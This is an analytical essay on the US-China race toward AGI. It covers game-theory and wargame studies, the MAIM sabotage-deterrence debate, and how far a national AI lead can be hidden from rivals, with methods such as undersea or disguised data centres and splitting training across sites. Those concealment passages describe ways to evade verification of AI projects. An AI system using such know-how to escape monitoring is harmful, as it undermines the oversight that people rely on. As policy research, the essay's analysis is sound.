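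Suppose that reaching AGI first is worth 100 and coming second is worth 20. Two countries moving at the same pace have equal chances, and a country that accelerates alone has a 75% chance of being first. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected payoff by 20, which is 25% of the 80-point difference between first and second. If acceleration causes a shared loss of 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and expect 50, although they would have expected 60 if neither had accelerated.

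If the shared cost is 30, neither country gains by accelerating first. But if one expects the other to accelerate, it gets 30 by doing the same and only 10 by holding back. Both can therefore keep holding back, but either one's suspicion that the other will accelerate is enough to start a race.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know and agree on the benefits and dangers, and that each chooses without seeing the other's choice. The countries are also equally capable, so the model cannot show what happens when a leader reveals its lead. It does show why each country would want evidence of the other's pace and precautions. In a version with repeated rounds, a country can discourage cheating by threatening to accelerate permanently, but only if it can detect the cheating. Abraham and colleagues therefore call for ways to share information and verify commitments.

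Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), reaches more pessimistic conclusions. It begins with a game in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding repeated rounds, powerful new weapons or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Like Abraham and colleagues, Root finds that cooperation becomes possible if the dangers both countries share are large enough. A leader that wanted to slow the race might therefore do more good by publishing evidence that its systems are dangerous than evidence that they are strong.

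### What players do

Simulation games use people instead of formulas, and people can bluff and misunderstand. In Intelligence Rising, players typically form four teams, which represent technology companies and governments such as those of the United States and China. The game's developers published their observations in 2024, after 43 sessions over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), they found that a race usually develops between the companies, which stress safety when they talk to governments but often neglect it internally. In some games, governments that think they are falling behind use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI.

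The companies' behaviour shows a weakness in relying on disclosure to make a race safer. They reveal the precautions that governments want to hear about and hide how little they do. In the formal models, by contrast, a state's capability is either hidden or known exactly, and nobody can lie about it.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, which tested how American policymakers might respond to news of a rival's plans. Participants advised the president in response to intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support.

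The participants had to judge whether either claim was technically believable. They often recommended more investment and looser energy rules, and some wanted to give AI companies access to classified data. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's, while those more worried about the dangers of AI were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

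In the RAND exercise, China had not shown that it could build AGI, or even announced its programme. The leak of its secret decision was enough to make many participants want to go faster. But RAND did not run a version without the intelligence reports, so the exercise cannot show how much difference they made. The participants also all played the American side, so nobody had to decide what China should reveal. Neither game offers a controlled comparison of secret and open races.

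### When the leader chooses what to show

A more basic limitation of the Armstrong and Emery-Xu models is that they fix in advance what each side knows, whereas a real leader can decide what to reveal after seeing how well it is doing. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest voluntary disclosure and spying as subjects for later work.

The earlier model gives a rough idea of what a leader would choose. With two bitter enemies and µ = 2, the leader can maintain a safety level of half its capability in a secret race, or one equal to the gap in capability between them in a public race. It therefore prefers publicity only when its rival is less than half as capable. But if leaders always revealed their progress when they were far ahead, a rival would infer from a leader's silence that the race was close, and would have more reason to reduce safety.

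A leader can also trade information for restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency, models a pact in which the follower gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Similarly, under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, countries that renounce nuclear weapons get help with peaceful nuclear technology.

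The present AI race is only partly public. China can test the models that American companies sell but not the ones they hold back, so it knows only the minimum size of the American lead. If the true lead is much larger, China may be cutting corners to win a race that is less close than it looks, and revealing the stronger models could make it more careful. But proof of a very large lead could provoke a preventive attack. If the true lead is small, the United States would gain little by proving it.

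## What must each side see for the threat of sabotage to deter?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to use the threat of preventive attack as a source of stability. If rivals are sure to sabotage any project that comes close to dominance, the leader may decide not to start one. But rivals can sabotage only the projects they know about, so the proposal depends on how much each side can see of the other.

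### The proposal

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published the proposal in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. He wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. They argue that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it, because a rival in control could dominate every other country, while a loss of control would endanger everyone, including the rival's own allies.

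They expect a threatened state to respond in stages, beginning by spying on the rival's projects. If it saw something alarming, it might sabotage the work covertly, then attack it openly through computer networks, then strike data centres with physical weapons. As a last resort, it could threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. This escalation ladder would give the rival a chance to back down at each step.

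A lead of a few months would not normally justify action as drastic as sabotage. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry mainly about intelligence recursion, in which a state that fully automated its AI research slightly before its rivals might improve its AI so quickly that nobody could catch up. They also doubt that a promise of restraint would calm those rivals. Russia, they argue, would not be reassured if the United States promised to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

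MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, the threatened state acts before the danger arrives, so it does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. It may not even need to admit responsibility, since a leader that expects some rival to ruin its project has a reason to hold back even if it does not know which rival would do it.

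Hendrycks and his co-authors think MAIM describes what states will do by default, without any treaty. Intelligence agencies already routinely spy on foreign AI companies and prepare cyberattacks. Frontier training needs data centres that are hard to put underground because they are so large and hot. Most companies guard their information poorly. A powerful state could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

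They do not think the default is safe, however, so they also recommend ways to make it more stable. States would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, make their escalation ladders known, and build data centres away from cities. They would also accept some outside checks on their AI work and avoid fortifying it in ways that rivals might find threatening.

### The call for a new Manhattan Project

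In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose this proposal, which they think assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of a disaster, without trying to stop the programme. They expect the programme to provoke hostile countermeasures that would leave the United States less secure.

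Unlike the original Manhattan Project, the commission's programme would have announced its purpose before it had built anything. Rivals would have had a reason to attack from the first day, and years in which to do it. A secret programme would avoid provoking them only until they found it. Hendrycks and his co-authors therefore object to any bid for dominance, whether public or secret. They want AI projects to be visible so that no state will attempt such a bid.

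### What the two sides have to know

The threat of sabotage deters only if the rival can tell how far the leader's project has progressed. Both sides must also know roughly which step would trigger sabotage, and the leader must believe that the rival is able and willing to act.

An example with illustrative numbers shows how these conditions fit together. Suppose a state could gain 100 by completing a forbidden project. If its rival sabotages the project, the state gains nothing and loses 20. If the rival mistakes permitted work for a forbidden project and sabotages it, the state also loses 20.

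| Situation | Chance of sabotage if the state crosses the line | Chance of sabotage if it holds back | Expected result of crossing | Expected result of holding back | What the state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival has a clear view | 90% | 10% | −8 | −2 | Holds back |
| The state hides its project | 50% | 10% | 40 | −2 | Crosses |
| The rival has many false alarms | 90% | 50% | −8 | −10 | Crosses |
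| Sabotage does no damage beyond the project | 90% | 10% | 10 | 0 | Crosses |

The main tension in MAIM is that the threat of sabotage deters only projects that rivals can see, so it gives a state a reason to make its projects harder to see. The second row shows this. If the project is hidden, crossing the line is worth 42 more than holding back, so the state would give up as much as 42 to keep it secret.

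A state that stays behind the line instead wants its rival to know that it is harmless, but it has much less to gain. If openness cut the chance of a mistaken attack from 10% to 2%, the state's expected loss would fall from 2 to 0.4. Unless false alarms are common or very destructive, MAIM gives a state that has crossed the line a much stronger reason to hide than it gives a harmless state to open up.

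The rival's readiness to act is also hard to demonstrate. A secret way into another country's computers is a clandestine capability in Green and Long's sense, so a rival that proved it could disrupt a data centre would show the leader what to repair. It could display its missiles without this risk, but using them would be near the top of the escalation ladder, where threats are hardest to believe. Covert sabotage may also fail as a warning, because if the leader's engineers blame a spoiled training run on a software bug, they will learn nothing about what the rival will tolerate.

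### Can a rival tell how far a project has got?

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that the United States and China could observe each other well enough. He describes four obstacles in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they may be poor guides to progress. DeepSeek spent much less on its R1 model, released in January 2025, than American companies did on comparable models, and it credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Senior officials in both the Biden and the Trump administrations said the model had surprised them. Arnold proposes that intelligence agencies also track algorithms, model designs, training data, skilled people and energy.

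Progress may also come too suddenly for spies to report it and governments to respond. AI development takes place at many companies and sites, including at least a dozen American developers. Arnold thinks spying is easier for China at present, because American companies are lax about security and Chinese ones are hard to infiltrate. However, many Chinese companies release open-weight models.

The last obstacle is that spying can cause a crisis. An agent who can measure a company's progress may also be able to steal its methods, and the company's government cannot easily tell which the agent came to do. Each side also has a reason to spread false information that makes its AI look weaker than it is.

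Arnold worries most about two kinds of mistake that this uncertainty could cause. In a false alarm, American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and order sabotage. In a missed warning, they might overlook a powerful new type of model until China was already dominant. Missing a real bid for dominance could be so damaging that a frightened government would attack on weak evidence. Its rival, knowing this, might attack first.

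False alarms could be frequent even if a state's spies were good. Suppose they recognise 90% of forbidden projects and mistake 10% of permitted ones for forbidden. If one project in 20 is forbidden, then out of 1,000 projects they correctly report 45 and wrongly report 95, so only about a third of their warnings are right. With the numbers used earlier for a preventive attack, a state needed to be 40% sure of the danger before it attacked, so it would not act on a single warning. If it feared the leader's success twice as much, it would need to be only 20% sure and would act on every warning. About two attacks in three would then hit a permitted project.

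The better MAIM works, the rarer forbidden projects become, and the more likely any given warning is to be false. A state that noticed this might stop believing its spies, and its rivals would then have less reason to fear sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply that these problems come from the race to superintelligence and would exist if nobody had proposed MAIM. A government that could not see its rival's projects would still fear them, and might still attack. MAIM at least includes measures to improve visibility and to begin with milder forms of sabotage. (Hendrycks is editor-in-chief of AI Frontiers, which published both Arnold's essay and the reply.)

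The reply answers the charge that MAIM creates the danger, but it does not show that MAIM would control it. If governments can't observe each other well enough, they may launch a series of mistaken attacks, whatever anyone calls the situation. The reply does count against secrecy, though, because a leader that hides its work cannot assume that uncertainty will keep its rivals from acting.

A rival may also know exactly what a project is doing and still fail to foresee the result. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, expects China to follow American AI closely, but points out that many influential people there doubt that today's kind of language model can lead to superintelligence.

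### Which step should bring sabotage?

Deterrence also needs a red line, a step that a state has warned its rival not to take. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, the state that gave the warning must be able to monitor whether the rival crosses it, and both must be able to communicate clearly where it is. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt frontier AI development.

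Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at recursion, when thousands of AI systems do fully automated research. Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a state could react. Developers already use AI for research, and its share of the work can grow gradually. If AI did 40% of a company's research one month and 45% the next, no single month would seem to justify an attack. Strategists call it salami slicing when a state takes what it wants in steps too small to fight over.

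Moving the line back does not solve the problem. A better programming model is usually also better at AI research, so a ban on dangerous research abilities could cover most new frontier models. A foreign government would also have to judge a model's abilities from outside, when the developers themselves often cannot predict how good their next model will be and can make a model much more capable after its main training has ended.

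*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the state would be threatening to act if its rival crossed a line that the state could not monitor without the inspections. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary AI projects or targets unrelated to AI. The rival would then have good reason to resist what looked like blackmail, and the state would have to be very suspicious of anything it learned this way.

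Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, make a similar point by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. A country under nuclear attack can see the missiles coming, usually knows who fired them, and has no doubt that its enemy has crossed a line. None of this is true when a company gradually improves its models. They also note that most people regard training an AI as a normal business activity and a missile strike on a data centre as an outrage. Governments would have to reverse these attitudes before they could treat a training run as an act of war.

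Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a line does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Many laws also require people to be "reasonable" without defining the word. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to attack any project that reached "AGI" would be too vague. They would start with a rough line and let governments refine it in talks. If the talks failed, a small act of sabotage could show a rival that it had gone too far. Attitudes can also change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

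The power grid example is weak evidence because nobody knows whether a rival would have attacked the grid without the threat. The legal comparison leaves out the courts, which decide what counts as reasonable and publish their decisions so that others know what to expect. Under MAIM, the frightened state decides whether its rival has gone too far. A vague threat may still deter a leader from an obvious dash for dominance, but it also gives the leader less reason to hold back, since a leader that cannot tell what is permitted may be attacked even if it shows restraint. The third row of the table shows how this can stop the threat from deterring.

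Timing matters as much as clarity. In the MIRI research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that states would have to detect and respond to dangerous work within its "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Suppose a rival takes two months to notice a recursion, one to confirm it and one to decide what to do. After those four months, it could still stop a recursion that needed six months to produce superintelligence, but not one that needed three. Abecassis fears that a breakout could take only days or weeks, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections range from months to years. Nobody can settle this yet, because no country has gone through a full recursion.

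Abecassis would prefer a much earlier line, such as a limit on making advanced chips or on gathering them in large data centres. Rivals could monitor such a limit more easily and would have longer to react if someone broke it. But it would also stop much harmless and profitable AI work, so the leader would give up much more by accepting it. Hendrycks and Khoja want to keep recursion as the starting point. They think that if it proves too close to superintelligence, the inspections MAIM encourages would help states enforce an earlier line.

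### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Within days of the MAIM proposal, three RAND researchers argued that a threat of sabotage may not deter, because a state that gives in also loses its AI programme (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*). If an attack destroys only what the state would have given up anyway, the state might as well go ahead, even with a one-in-ten chance of success, as the last row of the table illustrates.

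Abecassis adds that sabotage might only delay a determined state. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy and spread their work over more sites. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In simulation games Abecassis has taken part in, the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects. He has not yet seen this halt AI development, though he describes the sample as limited. A state could add harsher punishments, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, but these would be much more likely to lead to war.

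Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without stopping every project. A leader that expected sabotage would have to spend money and time protecting its sites, which would slow its research. It might also choose methods its rivals found less alarming than recursion. If it instead fortified its sites and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that it was seeking dominance and could justify stronger action.

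When the lead is short, a delay may also matter more than Abecassis allows. A six-month delay to the American programme would erase the present American lead if China kept working at full speed. But if the United States sabotaged China in return, both programmes would slow down and the gap might stay the same.

It is harder to tell whether a rival would dare to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to weigh the danger of American superintelligence against that of nuclear war, and might prefer to wait. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to show that a vague warning can deter. Both arguments seem fair, but together they count against MAIM. If vague American threats deter attacks on the power grid well enough to protect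 it, they may also protect American data centres from the sabotage that is supposed to restrain American companies.

Michael Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, has since restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The earlier RAND critique warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side would study the other's AI obsessively and be prone to misread it.

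Hendrycks and Khoja regard the risk of premature attacks as also caused by the race. They reject the RAND critics' description of MAIM as coercive, because they see sabotage as self-defence against a state that is trying to dominate everyone else. They have the better argument for now on Mazarr's point about targets, because a rival could slow down the one or two largest training projects without destroying an entire industry, as long as those projects depend on a few huge sites. Their case would weaken if companies learned to spread training over many small sites.

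Delaney has tried to estimate how likely the whole argument is to hold. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will take action that delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that all of this happens.

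These are one analyst's guesses, and moving each of them ten points down or up would change the result from 25% to 15% or 39%. Delaney treats the three steps as largely independent but admits that they affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects a fierce American response. The 25% is the chance of a long delay to AI, and the resulting stand-off would not necessarily last. He also notes that if Washington expected China to act and expected to give way itself, its best strategy might be not to race "(visibly)", which leaves open the possibility of racing in secret.

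### How well should a leader guard its AI?

Barnett and Scher say that MAIM would require AI projects to be secure enough to keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but insecure enough for rival states to follow their progress and sabotage them. Delaney says people who prefer MAIM to an American race should oppose the highest level of protection for American AI companies. Rivals that could monitor the projects and sabotage them by cyberattack would have less reason to use missiles.

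Leaving this gap open may unavoidably invite theft, because a Chinese spy who could disrupt an American training run could perhaps also copy the model. One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, partly welcomed this because theft makes the two countries more evenly matched and so reduces the danger of domination. That may be good for stability, but few leaders would spend billions of dollars on a model and leave it where a rival could take it.

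A leader could reveal how much computing power it has, where the chips are and broadly what they are doing, while guarding model weights and training methods as closely as possible. Rivals would then know when a project was growing dangerous, and they could still attack the buildings or their power supply. But the tight security would leave them with little except the more violent forms of sabotage, which they would be slower to use.

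Most of MAIM's critics would make AI harder to attack. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States fortifies its AI projects, threatens massive retaliation for sabotage, and deliberately makes its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM would be without clear rules. Hendrycks and Khoja think this alternative would cause panic. They want projects to stay "visible and vulnerable", because a rival that could neither see a project nor stop it by mild means might go straight to war.

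Mazarr proposes a gentler version, in which the United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI. Each would learn as much as possible about the other's progress, try to keep up with it, and hide, disperse and defend its own AI facilities. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that no country gets a sudden chance to dominate. He argues that peace in the Cold War came from each side's ability to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM both sides would constantly threaten to strike first.

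If both countries hide and disperse their facilities, as Mazarr proposes, each will find it harder to learn about the other's progress, but he also wants them to know as much as possible about it. The two aims are compatible only if a country can follow what a rival's models can do without knowing where they run. Karl Mueller, another of the RAND critics, has also moved towards protection. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and preparing to counter new weapons that a rival might build with AI, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

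### A public threat and a classified plan

The United States has no declared policy on what it would do if another state sabotaged its AI companies or stole their models. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, who put a national deterrence strategy among the ten most important tasks in AI security. The strategy would consist of a detailed, largely classified document to guide American agencies and a short, deliberately less specific public statement to warn foreign governments that theft or sabotage would have consequences, such as economic sanctions.

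This is an example of selective disclosure. The United States would show that it is determined to respond, but hide its exact options and intelligence sources. Keeping the options vague would let officials fit the response to the incident, and spare them a choice between carrying out an unwise threat and losing credibility by ignoring it. Gekker and colleagues think American agencies can usually identify who was behind a major cyberattack, but find it harder to prove this in public. The plan would therefore have to cover how to respond when the accused government denies responsibility.

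They also warn that a public list of protected AI assets could show rivals what is most valuable and where the United States feels vulnerable. A general promise to defend frontier AI would carry less of this risk. But the assets belong to private companies. A rival may doubt that Washington would start a confrontation on behalf of a private company, and a vaguer promise would strengthen that doubt.

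The proposed strategy conflicts with MAIM. MAIM works only if China can threaten American AI projects, and the strategy is meant to deter China from sabotaging them. Washington could threaten to sabotage Chinese projects while promising to punish sabotage of its own, but China would hardly see that as mutual. If China adopted the same policy, both countries would be better protected from sabotage but less able to stop a bid for dominance.

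### When would MAIM reward openness?

MAIM gives a leader a good reason to reveal its progress if the leader is staying behind the line that would provoke sabotage, can prove it, and has a rival that would otherwise fear it had crossed that line. The leader would want to show how much computing power it had, how it was using that power, and how far people still directed its research. It would have little reason to publish its training methods. Openness would help more if the rival's intelligence were poor, because false alarms would be more likely.

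A leader that intends to cross the line that would provoke sabotage has a strong reason to hide its project, and that reason grows with the damage sabotage would do. If sabotage would do little damage, MAIM gives the leader no reason to hold back or to hide. A more effective threat therefore makes good monitoring both more necessary and harder to achieve.

The case for openness does not yet apply to the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to forbid recursion, but they say that most frontier AI companies are planning for it. If American companies were completely open about their work now, China would see them preparing for recursion. Washington would first have to decide to forbid it and be able to enforce the ban. Until then, a credible Chinese threat of sabotage would be more likely to push frontier research into fortified or secret sites than to stop it.

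Barnett and Scher suggest making agreements against secrecy early, before states have much to conceal. For example, countries could ban data centres in bunkers and submarines, or begin tracking the location of all AI chips. The earlier example shows why timing matters. When the prize for a forbidden project was 100, secrecy was worth 42 to the state. If the prize were only 20, secrecy would be worth 2, and the state would lose little by giving it up.

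## Can a national lead in frontier AI be kept secret?

A state leading in AI that wants to hide its work has to hide buildings, chips, employees, products and ideas. Rivals can photograph its buildings from orbit, but not its training methods. A project's existence, its size, the ability of its models and the way it makes them are therefore not equally easy to hide.

### Finding data centres from orbit

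Size is the hardest of these to hide, because the largest AI data centres use as much electricity as a city. San Diego, for comparison, draws about 800 megawatts (MW) on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW for its computing hardware, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW.

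Epoch AI finds AI data centres without access to secret intelligence. It learns of sites from company announcements, news reports and social media, and sometimes finds one by chance while looking for another. It then buys satellite images and searches local permit databases. According to its *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the building, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby.

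Cooling equipment also reveals a data centre's size, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated that they could remove 210.5 MW of heat. A permit document gave almost exactly the same capacity. But the method can produce large errors. Epoch AI once mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, and got an impossible 1.5 GW for one building.

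Epoch AI expects its figure to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. The real figure for New Carlisle is therefore probably between 740 and 1,450 MW, so it may not be larger than Colossus 2. But a rival deciding whether to worry needs to know only roughly how much computing power the country has and how fast the total is growing, not which American site is largest. The images show cleared land and unfinished buildings long before the chips arrive. In the same ranking, the Microsoft site is projected to reach 2,263 MW in 2028.

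Smaller sites are easier to miss. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a likely range of 30% to 79%. The database concentrates on sites that will eventually use at least 100 MW, most of them American. Some large data centres also lack the usual visible signs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. An intelligence agency with its own satellites and spies should do better than Epoch AI, but how much better is secret.

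Chinese sites are visible from above too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with 170 MW of power and computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common measure. Horinger has 18% as much power as Colossus 2 but, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, only 7% as much computing capacity, because its Huawei chips do less computation per unit of electricity. A rival that looked only at the site's power would greatly overestimate its computing capacity.

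### Following the chips

A state could hide a data centre and still reveal the chips inside it, because few companies make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. These manufacturers' customers also publish accounts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* (2026) for its estimates of chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half its data-centre revenue. It then checks analysts' estimates for each customer against that customer's reported spending.

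Customs records show where AI chips go, and Epoch AI uses them to estimate that 72% of the AI computing power made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips made there. Smuggling also leaves traces in trade data. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap of about $3 billion is consistent with smuggling, though trade data alone cannot prove it.

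Estimates of total AI computing power are fairly good for the United States and worse for China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median figure, 660,000, would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. If the estimate for the other two thirds is right, China's total could be anywhere from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100-equivalents.

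### How large could a hidden site be?

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives the most detailed published answer. It examines when a treaty banning large AI projects would become impossible to enforce. A site with about 10,000 H100s, drawing 10 MW, is still mostly detectable if nobody has tried to hide it. It needs large water-cooled equipment that looks odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest.

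A data centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and one with 100 fits entirely in a 12-metre container. An automated classifier that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones.

A state could keep a larger computing site secret by deliberately concealing it. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. They also use chip sales to estimate an even rougher upper limit on the number of hidden chips. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and further work could probably account for many of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million that could be in unknown locations. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10,000 figure rests on a single open study and that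 intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

A state would also have to hide the electricity supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the demand of 100,000 H100 chips at about 130 MW. Reactors on some aircraft carriers produce more than that, so a state might be able to power a data center of that size without connecting it to the public grid.

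A state could try to hide a data center on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that power cables and cold water could supply and cool 100,000 H100 chips there. Satellites would probably not detect the warmer water. The main difficulty is repairs. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was interrupted about every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and many common faults need a person to unplug or clean a part.

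A rival would be most likely to notice an undersea project during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and building the sealed steel vessels for the computers takes similar skills. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cable, and commercial ships broadcast their positions. Teague and colleagues therefore consider an underground site, or one disguised as an ordinary factory, more likely.

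The leader could instead divide the work among several small sites. *Import AI 398* (Clark, 2025) described a Google DeepMind technique that cuts the data passing between distant data centres during training by a factor of 100. But more sites also mean more chances of discovery. If a rival had an independent 20% chance of finding each of ten sites, it would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. A rival that found one would know that the leader was hiding something, which may frighten it more than the size of the site.

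A hidden site would add little for the United States. The biggest that Koopmanschap and Barten consider would have about an eighth of New Carlisle's power. Grok 3, a leading model of early 2025, was trained on about 100,000 H100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*, but frontier AI has advanced a long way since. A secret site would be more useful to a state that wanted to break a treaty after everyone else had stopped.

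### A secret project in a visible building

The easiest way to hide an American project would be to run it in a publicly known data centre. From orbit, chips training a military system look the same as chips answering customers' questions. Epoch AI says that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who is using it or how much of it they use, because the rental agreements are often secret.

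Katzke and Futerman take a more confident view in AI Frontiers. They expect a superintelligence project to need dedicated infrastructure that rivals could easily distinguish from ordinary AI development. That was more plausible in early 2025 than it is now, because American companies have since built gigawatt sites for commercial reasons, and a rival can no longer infer much from a site's size alone.

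People are more likely to give such a project away. It would need many of the best researchers, and a rival could notice if they changed jobs or stopped publishing, as the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed when papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing. Contractors, officials and members of Congress would also have to know something about the project. The Soviet Union learned of the atomic bomb work almost as soon as it began, despite wartime censorship. A leading state might keep a project's exact purpose secret for longer, especially if the project looked like a company's normal research.

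### What a rival can learn by being a customer

A rival state can test any model on sale, using someone else's account if the company does not serve that state. Models that companies have not released are harder to judge, even for the leading state's own government. The Washington Times (2025) reported that policymakers in Washington were only slowly acknowledging how little they knew about what happens inside private AI companies.

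A rival can also distill a commercially available model by training its own model on the answers. This works best when the answers include the reasoning, because the rival's model can then imitate the steps as well as the result. DeepSeek demonstrated the technique by using its own R1 model to produce about 800,000 training examples, which made several much smaller models far better at mathematics and programming.

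Distillation can let the rival skip some of the most expensive trial and error, but it does not give the rival the leader's weights or show how the leader trained the model. The rival still needs a good model to start from, and the copy usually remains weaker than the original.

Companies can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and hiding the model's reasoning. OpenAI has shown customers only summaries of that reasoning since its first reasoning model in 2024, citing competitive advantage as one reason. These measures slow a rival down, but a company that wants a billion users cannot check each one carefully. It can fully prevent distillation only by not selling the model, but then it would lose the revenue that funds the next one.

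### Methods, and the surprise of DeepSeek-R1

Satellites cannot detect training methods. If a company finds a way to get the same ability from half the computing power, its data centres look the same from above. Companies therefore disclose little about their methods, and many disclose little about their equipment either. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no indication of which hardware was used for at least 40% of leading models. DeepSeek has reportedly trained on Huawei chips but does not mention this in its technical reports.

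The release of DeepSeek's R1 model is the best-known case of a rival's progress surprising a government. OpenAI had announced its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. It said it had trained o1 by rewarding successful reasoning, but kept the details secret. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and it performed about as well as o1 on many tests of mathematics and programming.

DeepSeek had not hidden much, however. It put a preview of R1 online in November 2024. In December it published a long paper in English on the model R1 was built on, reporting that it had used 2,048 Nvidia chips and that the final training run had cost under $6 million. Anyone who read the paper could have seen that DeepSeek was close to the frontier. Officials seem to have been surprised because they judged China's progress by its limited supply of chips and were not following a little-known company.

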